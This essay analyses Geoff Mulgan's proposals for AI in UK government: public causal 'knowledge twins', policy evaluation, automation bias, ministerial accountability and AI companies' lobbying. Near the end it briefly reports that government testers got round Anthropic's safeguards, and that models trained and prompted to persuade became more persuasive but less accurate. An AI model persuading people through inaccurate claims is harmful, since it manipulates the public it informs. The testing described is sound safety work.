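One slide from Mulgan's 2025 talk lists the contents of a child-protection dataset, including who reported a concern, what type of concern it was, earlier referrals, the parents' ages and how often the household had moved. Software could learn a lot from these fields, but none of them records what the child told a social worker. Mulgan proposes enriching the twin with tacit knowledge, and in his January essay he also wants services to draw on citizens' lived experience. But when an official turns a mother's account of living with debt into an entry in a model, the entry may leave out as much as the records did. Publishing the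 model helps because the mother, or a charity that knows many people like her, can read the entry and object.

The third step is to formalise models, and Mulgan would build on existing tools. A systems map is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A knowledge graph stores such links in a database, which can also list the studies supporting each one. A digital twin runs the links as a simulation. The Alan Turing Institute (2023) had likewise urged government, in a white paper on resilience, to distil the essential causal mechanisms from complex systems and to build models collectively. Some officials have started this work. In the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, a UK analyst describes prototypes that let users adjust parts of a policy and see what might follow.

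### An invented job programme

A made-up example helps explain the remaining steps, synthesis and learning. A ministry plans to spend £20 million on coaching 10,000 unemployed people. It believes that 40% of them would find work anyway and that coaching will raise this to 46%. That would mean 600 more people in work, at a cost of about £33,000 each.

A twin would also show how uncertain the estimate is. For example, the evidence might be consistent with an effect of anywhere from 1 to 11 points.

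| Effect on employment | Extra jobs | Cost per extra job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 100 | £200,000 |
| 6 points | 600 | about £33,000 |
| 11 points | 1,100 | about £18,000 |

The range is uneven when converted into cost per job. If the ministry has underestimated the effect by 5 points, each job costs £15,000 less than it expected, but if it has overestimated the effect by the same amount, each job costs £167,000 more.

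Once the ministry publishes all this, outsiders can check it. An economist can ask where the 6 points came from. A trial with 750 people in each group would produce a range roughly this wide, so the economist can look for that trial and see whether its participants resembled the people the programme will serve. A local charity may know that the trial took place in a city with plenty of vacancies, while half the new participants live in towns with few. An opposition party can ask whether the people coached will take jobs that other applicants would have got. If that happens with one job in five, only 480 of the jobs are extra, and each costs about £42,000.

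Synthesis for a decision brings in the other things that matter, such as whether jobcentres have enough staff and what else the ministry could do with £20 million. Mulgan wants the twins to "heavily rely" on government language models, which he says can increasingly combine several kinds of knowledge in a digestible form. For the job programme, a model could read evaluations of earlier schemes and notes from jobcentre staff, draft a short summary for the minister, and explain why the range is so wide.

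Such a summary can also put some political principles above others without anyone noticing, as the Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, drafted in early 2025, warned. For example, a draft that ranks schemes by cost per job will place those for people who are easy to employ above those for people who have been out of work for ten years, and the minister may want the opposite. Some of the paper's technical complaints are now out of date, but this risk does not depend on how capable the model is.

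Then the ministry has to learn from the results. Suppose 20,000 people apply and it fills the 10,000 places by lottery. Comparing the winners with the losers would measure the effect to within about 1.4 percentage points. If the effect is 3 points, the programme has produced about 300 extra jobs at £67,000 each, and even at the top of the margin of error each job cost about £45,000. The ministry would correct its entry and, if it took the result seriously, change the programme.

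It should also keep the old entry. *Digital Twins Are Not Enough. We Need Decision Twins* (Srivastava and Bunge, 2026) gives the example of a city that discovers an error in the drainage map it used during a flood. The city should correct the map but keep the version its officials relied on, with a record of who decided what and why. Otherwise a ministry could replace the 6 with a 3, and nobody could later tell whether the original decision had been reasonable.

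British departments often fail to collect the evidence this step needs. In 2021 the National Audit Office reported that only 8% of £432 billion of spending on major projects had robust plans for evaluating its impact. The twins would therefore require a great deal of new evaluation, which language models cannot supply by summarising existing studies.

### Disputed causes and reluctant ministers

Many causal claims in social policy are harder to test than claims about coaching, which a lottery can settle. Laura Gilbert, who used to lead the data science team in 10 Downing Street, describes one in *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026). In April 2022 the Ministry of Justice told prison staff in England and Wales to stop calling prisoners "residents". Gilbert found good evidence that negative labels change how others treat a person, and that perceived stigma predicts reoffending.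 But she found mixed support for the classic claim that calling people criminals makes them criminals, and could find no clean study of the word "resident". She thinks officials should have found this research, admitted its limits and made their judgment openly. A knowledge twin could include such an entry, recording that the effect is unknown and may be harmful.

Disagreements are harder to handle when a model joins many such links. Research on Colombia, reported in Political Quarterly, found that using data science to reallocate 10% of public funds could improve the government's performance against its targets by up to 50%. The estimate depends on how the model connects one field to another, such as schooling to child health. Two competent teams could draw those connections differently, and a ministry that published both versions would still have to settle on one budget.

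Gilbert's larger example is Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform of probation that the ministry launched in 2014 without a pilot. It gave low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paid them partly by results. But data on reoffending take two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute them to a particular company. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. Instead, the number of further offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million.

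A published model would have had to show how the ministry would measure each company's results, which would have made the flaw plain. But ministers went ahead despite objections from probation staff, and a twin, like the warnings about Robodebt, could not have forced anyone to stop. In *Public policymaking*, Dan MacQuillan makes a more general version of this point, arguing that AI cannot address the structural issues that stop policy from changing.

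Ministers also have reasons to avoid publishing their assumptions. A minister who predicts 6 points and gets 3 is easier to attack than one who promised "new opportunities". Gilbert has seen policymakers choose effects so distant or diluted that nobody could tell whether the policy had worked. Mulgan's best answer dates from his time at Nesta, which held that politicians have every right to ignore evidence but no right to be ignorant of it. On this view, a minister can still go ahead with a weak programme but cannot later claim that nobody knew it was weak.

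That sets out what ministers owe the public but gives them little incentive to provide it. In his 2025 talk, Mulgan suggested trust as an incentive. Among people who feel they have a say in what government does, 69% trust their national government, compared with 22% of those who feel they don't. But people who already trust the government may be more likely to believe that it listens to them, and being able to read a ministry's causal model is much less than having a say in its decisions.

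A twin could also make government timid, since evidence exists only for what somebody has tried. In *Definitions, digital and distance*, an essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, Gavin Freeguard warns that many AI systems embed the past through their data, assumptions and power relationships. Mulgan seems aware of the danger. In *Analysis is not enough. Social sciences should propose solutions* (Mulgan, 2026), published this December, he complained that universities had offered very few proposals to a government eager for ideas, and asked why so little work explores what democracy, health or libraries could be in a generation or two.

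### Other plans for AI in government

The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's policy organisation, has a more ambitious plan for automation. In *Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI*, Large and Wain (2026) report that the resources going into UK public services rose by almost 25% between 2019 and 2024, but output rose by only 14%. They blame a model in which serving more people means hiring more staff. They would give every citizen a digital identity that connects their records, build shared platforms for services such as health and education, and add a "system-intelligence layer" that turns millions of interactions into early warnings. Government would then "signal and steer" by setting thresholds, watching live data and stepping in when a service drifts.

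Live data can show that something is happening without showing why. In the invented job programme, a live display would show 4,600 of the 10,000 participants in work, at about £4,300 each, and the programme would look very successful. The display would not show that 4,000 of them would have found work anyway. To know that, the ministry needs a comparison group or a good model of what would have happened without the coaching. Mulgan wants it to publish this kind of knowledge.

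The Tony Blair Institute proposed its own twin in *Governing in the Age of AI*, a 2024 report with the AI company Faculty. This "National Policy Twin" would help ministers and policymakers take strategic decisions. Its intended users are inside government, whereas Mulgan's twin is for "all to see". In September 2026 Blair warned that politicians who failed to adapt to AI would suffer "profound and compounding disadvantage" (Harding, 2026, *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair*), and the Institute now calls for a stronger centre to drive technology across the state. Mulgan also wants a strong centre, but mainly to combine different kinds of advice. Both plans depend on a state that, according to Re:State's *The Scaling State*, has struggled to turn its digital ambitions into results.

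The Institute for Government is more concerned with the officials who will use these systems. It argues that as language models take over gathering and summarising written evidence, officials will add most value by knowing what nobody has written down, such as which hospital targets managers are gaming and how. But junior officials have traditionally built their expertise by doing the reading and summarising themselves. The Institute suggests reserving some of this work for them at first, while testing alternatives such as apprenticeships with senior colleagues or early postings to the front line. Mulgan's proposal also needs a solution to this problem, because a twin drafted by a language model depends on officials who know the subject well enough to spot wrong entries.

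### What UK government tools have achieved

Most of the AI that British officials use today does simpler work than any of these plans describe. Consult, a tool from the government's Incubator for AI, sorts responses to public consultations, a thousand times faster than human analysts according to the government. In 2025 the Scottish Government tried it on responses from more than 2,000 people about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Officials compared its results with their own analysis and found them nearly identical. That comparison is more useful than the speed figure because it tests whether the tool does the job properly.

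Justice Transcribe, which records and summarises probation officers' meetings with offenders, has covered more than 150,000 meetings and saved 25,000 staff hours, or about ten minutes a meeting. In a larger trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024, about 20,000 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day.

When the Department for Business and Trade evaluated Copilot in the same months, people who used it wrote better summaries faster, but they analysed data in spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately than colleagues without it. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. Today's models are far more capable, so the spreadsheet result probably no longer holds, but the department would have to test the quality of the work again to know.

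Decisions are harder to assess than spreadsheets. A probation officer who saves ten minutes can spend them talking to the offender, or the service can give the officer more cases. A summary may help the next officer see a pattern across several meetings, or it may omit a hesitation that would have worried a colleague reading the original notes. The hours saved would be the same in each case. With a knowledge twin, the Ministry of Justice would have to state whether it expects Justice Transcribe to reduce reoffending, and by how much. Reoffending data take two years to arrive, so the ministry would also need to start comparing offices with and without the tool before all of them have it.

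## 2026: human judgment, responsibility and the power of AI companies

Mulgan wants people to keep the final judgment in government even when machines do most of the reading and drafting. His argument starts by defining intelligence as the ability to choose between options rather than the speed of a machine. In *AI, AGI and the future*, he traces the word to the Latin for choosing between things. A choice can only be good or bad for some purpose and in some setting. For example, software that sends out ambulances can minimise the average response time, but somebody first has to decide whether the average matters more than how long people in remote villages wait. Mulgan thinks no formula can settle this, because the things people value have no common unit.

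He also distinguishes intelligence from wisdom. In a January 2024 Carnegie Council interview, *Cuando la ciencia se encuentra con el poder, con Geoff Mulgan*, he said that wisdom involves ethics, being able to combine many ways of thinking, and paying close attention to the human, historical and cultural context. He thought algorithms were very bad at all of this, and that decades of rapid progress in computing had done little to increase collective wisdom.

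Part of this is now out of date. A current language model can set out who would lose from a new ambulance policy, and argue each side's case, about as well as many officials. If the only reason to leave such judgments to people is that machines are bad at them, that reason gets weaker with every new model. Mulgan's other reason holds up better. He told Carnegie Council that many questions people call ethical are really political, because they concern what a community decides to do about its risks. Villagers who think the ambulance policy unfair can vote out the politicians who chose it. They would lose that power if a machine chose the policy, even if it chose wisely. But this is a reason for people to choose the policy, not for a person to approve each ambulance, so a government still has to work out which individual decisions need human judgment.

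### Cognitive rearmament

Human judgment is a weaker safeguard if people are getting worse at it, and in September 2026 Mulgan argued that they may be. *Collective stupidity is a security threat* (Mulgan, 2026) called for "cognitive rearmament", a national effort to improve people's ability to think for themselves and resist manipulation. He wrote that IQ scores began to fall around the start of the century in some rich countries, including the UK, Germany and Denmark. Scores in PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds, peaked in 2012 and have since dropped sharply in reading, maths and science. In high-income countries, 25% of adults cannot use mathematical reasoning to judge whether a statement is valid, compared with 35% in the US.

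Mulgan was responding to the UK's planned National Centre for Information Defence, which Andy Burnham had announced that week. Sweden already has a psychological defence agency, and France has a similar unit, VIGINUM, in the prime minister's office. As evidence of the threat, Mulgan cited estimates that Russia spends $2 billion on cognitive warfare and China nearly $10 billion. After floods killed more than 200 people in Valencia in 2024, a Chinese operation posed as a Spanish human rights group and spread calls to overthrow the government.

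Mulgan thinks the task requires much more than a defence agency. Schools would teach critical thinking from primary age, as Finland does with lessons on disinformation, and public broadcasters would make adult education a main duty. New institutions would protect elections from deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video). New laws would discourage large-scale lying, building on consumer law, which already punishes false advertising, and on a 2026 Welsh law against lies in political communication. These laws are the riskiest of the measures, because whoever decides what counts as a political lie gains some power over the opposition's arguments.

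AI cannot have started the declines. IQ scores began to fall two decades before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and PISA scores had been falling for ten years. Mulgan does not quite claim that AI started them. He describes an "unhappy combination" of smarter machines and possibly duller people, and also blames technology platforms that profit from compulsive use, although IQ scores began to fall before most of those platforms existed. Chatbots could still make matters worse, and several teams have tested whether they do.

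*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first trial, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had been given the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had worked alone throughout.

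The 17-point gap was probably an overestimate. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with GPT-5 could pass that test by copying its answers. A second trial avoided this problem by first testing everyone without help. Among the 585 people in the final sample, the gap was six points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Results also varied widely among people with the assistant, depending on how they said they had used it.

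| Use of the assistant | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| No access | 77% | 7% |
| Mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Mainly for hints or clarification | 76% | 5% |
| Had access but did not use it | 89% | 7% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so these figures cannot prove that asking for answers caused the low scores. But all four groups had done about equally well on the first, unaided problems.

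*Faster Completion, Less Learning* describes a similar result from schools, in a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in maths practice but 17% worse in the exam, which they took without it. According to Liu and colleagues, a version designed to act as a tutor reduced some of the harm. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone, though this may be because weaker solvers ask more often. The paper suggests software that lets people try first and then offers partial hints.

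These experiments support the Institute for Government's worry about junior officials who no longer do their own reading. The experiments were short, though, and measured how people performed after losing the assistant. An official may never lose it but will have to notice when it is wrong, which is a different skill from solving fractions.

### Whether officials can correct a machine

The usual objection to relying on human oversight is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but says its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

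In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three public administration experiments from the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. In the second study, though, they were more likely to follow either kind of advice when it predicted low performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The third study, which tested civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal, found neither greater trust in the algorithm nor this ethnic bias. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

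Police officers given AI recommendations behaved similarly in *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023). They trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional judgment, and explanations had no effect on their trust. An experienced officer may therefore catch a faulty recommendation, but a fair system will do little to correct a prejudiced officer. The finding also casts doubt on whether explanations would have fixed the Dutch benefits system, whose reviewers could not see why a score was high. Even with the reasons, they might have accepted the scores that fitted their suspicions.

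Training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public and found that the cadets changed their judgments much less often after receiving advice. They responded to how confident the advice was, and hardly at all to whether it came from an AI system or a human analyst. However, sticking to a first judgment is only useful when that judgment was right.

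The best evidence for Mulgan's position comes from real casework. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which an algorithm gave real-time support to child protection workers deciding where to send investigators. Admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk of harm but did not mechanically follow the algorithm's predictions. Grimon and Mills calculated that combining people with the algorithm would be more efficient and fairer than letting the algorithm decide alone.

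Agencies need trials like this because they can learn very little from how often officials overrule a system. Suppose software recommends approving or refusing 1,000 claims, 50 of its recommendations are wrong, and officials overrule 50. If they overrule the 50 wrong ones, no errors remain, but if they choose at random, they will correct two or three errors and turn 47 or 48 good decisions into bad ones, leaving about 95 errors instead of 50. An agency could find out which is happening by slipping in cases whose correct answers it already knows.

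### Who answers for a decision

Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and head of the UK civil service, described civil servants' constitutional position in a lecture on 10 November 2026, *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* (Romeo, 2026). She cited the Carltona principle, from a 1943 Court of Appeal case, which treats officials' decisions as those of ministers. Civil servants have no legal personality separate from the minister's, and Romeo said this remains the core principle under which they work.

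Under the Carltona principle, if an official refuses a claim on a model's advice, the minister has refused it and cannot blame the software, just as the minister could not blame a junior clerk. Responsibility is less clear if no official looks at the claim, because the principle concerns people who act for a minister. Parliament dealt with this for benefits in the Social Security Act 1998, which lets a computer make decisions as long as an official is responsible for its operation.

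A minister can still be responsible for thousands of decisions without understanding how the department made any of them, as Robodebt showed. Mulgan would start by training ministers. He complained to Carnegie Council that a person can become prime minister without an hour of training, and said every country needs at least an academy for politicians. China's ministers do residential training every year, and Australia has opened an academy of the kind he wants. Training would help ministers ask how often a system is wrong and who would notice. To answer, the department may need information that only the system's supplier has, and the Carltona principle does not cover suppliers.

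### Seven tactics

In August 2026 Mulgan accused the leading AI companies of keeping public institutions weak. *The AI distraction machine* (Mulgan, 2026) begins with a contradiction. To raise money, AI leaders have to describe their technology as transformative, but if it is, private companies are hardly the right people to guide it. He argued that they get round this with seven tactics:

- They distract, by funding ethics centres and model safety work as an alternative to laws.
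- They amplify talk of human extinction, which draws attention away from present problems such as facial recognition.
- They mystify AI by describing it as something close to magic.
- They feint, by calling for regulation in public and lobbying against it in private.
- They co-opt governments by getting their own people into key positions.
- They threaten to take investment elsewhere.
- They block any new institution that could challenge them.

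Mulgan reports that around 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington, and puts the industry's federal lobbying budget at more than $40 million for the first half of 2026. But his theory fits almost anything a company does, since opposing a law counts as blocking and supporting one can count as a feint. A fairer test is whether companies support specific rules that go against their own interests.

The evidence from autumn 2026 was mixed. In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, under which the government could block a model only after persuading a court that catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. But in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario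 Amodei, proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government stop risky training. Such laws would bind Anthropic too. Axios's *AI leaders beg* reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control.

Mulgan also counts the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced models, among the distractions. He called its work important but said it addressed a tiny fraction of the risks and had little real-world impact. As an example, he said the first warnings about Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models came from Amazon.

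The Institute's record is better than that. Its researchers led a study, published in *Science* in December 2025, in which nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked to chatbots about political issues. Training and prompting the models to persuade made them considerably more persuasive but less accurate, a finding relevant to any plan for cognitive rearmament. The Institute has also affected products. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that British and American government testers had found a way round its safeguards, and that it had redesigned them as a result.

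But Anthropic had chosen to give the testers access, and a company with more to hide could refuse. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised legislation on AI, but it had still not appeared by August 2026, according to the Labour MP Allison Gardner's foreword to *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group.

### Dependence on suppliers

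AI companies also gain power by selling to the state. Mackenzie-Gray Scott reports that the UK public sector has more than 1,500 AI contracts, worth £3.35 billion, and that the total value of such contracts grew by more than 800% between 2018 and 2025. The government has partnerships with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Palantir.

Suppose a department uses one company's model to sort benefit claims, and changing supplier would cost £3 million in new software, testing and training. When the contract is renewed, the company can charge almost £3 million more than a rival and still be the cheaper choice. Leaving costs even more if the department no longer has staff who can do the work themselves. The government may also hesitate to regulate the company. Mulgan describes the threat to withdraw investment, but a supplier could also threaten to withdraw its service. His own plans could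 add to the problem, since knowledge twins would rely heavily on language models, and he would have to make sure that the state could replace those models.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes that approval for high-risk systems should expire after a fixed time, and that a department should need fresh permission to use a system for a new purpose. He also wants regular audits, mandatory incident reporting, open-source alternatives and an independent authority with enforcement powers. The authority would resemble the Machine Intelligence Commission that Mulgan proposed in 2016. It would need an act of Parliament, but departments could put some of the other measures into their next contracts. They could buy only from suppliers that agree to let officials test the system and to help move the data to a competitor.
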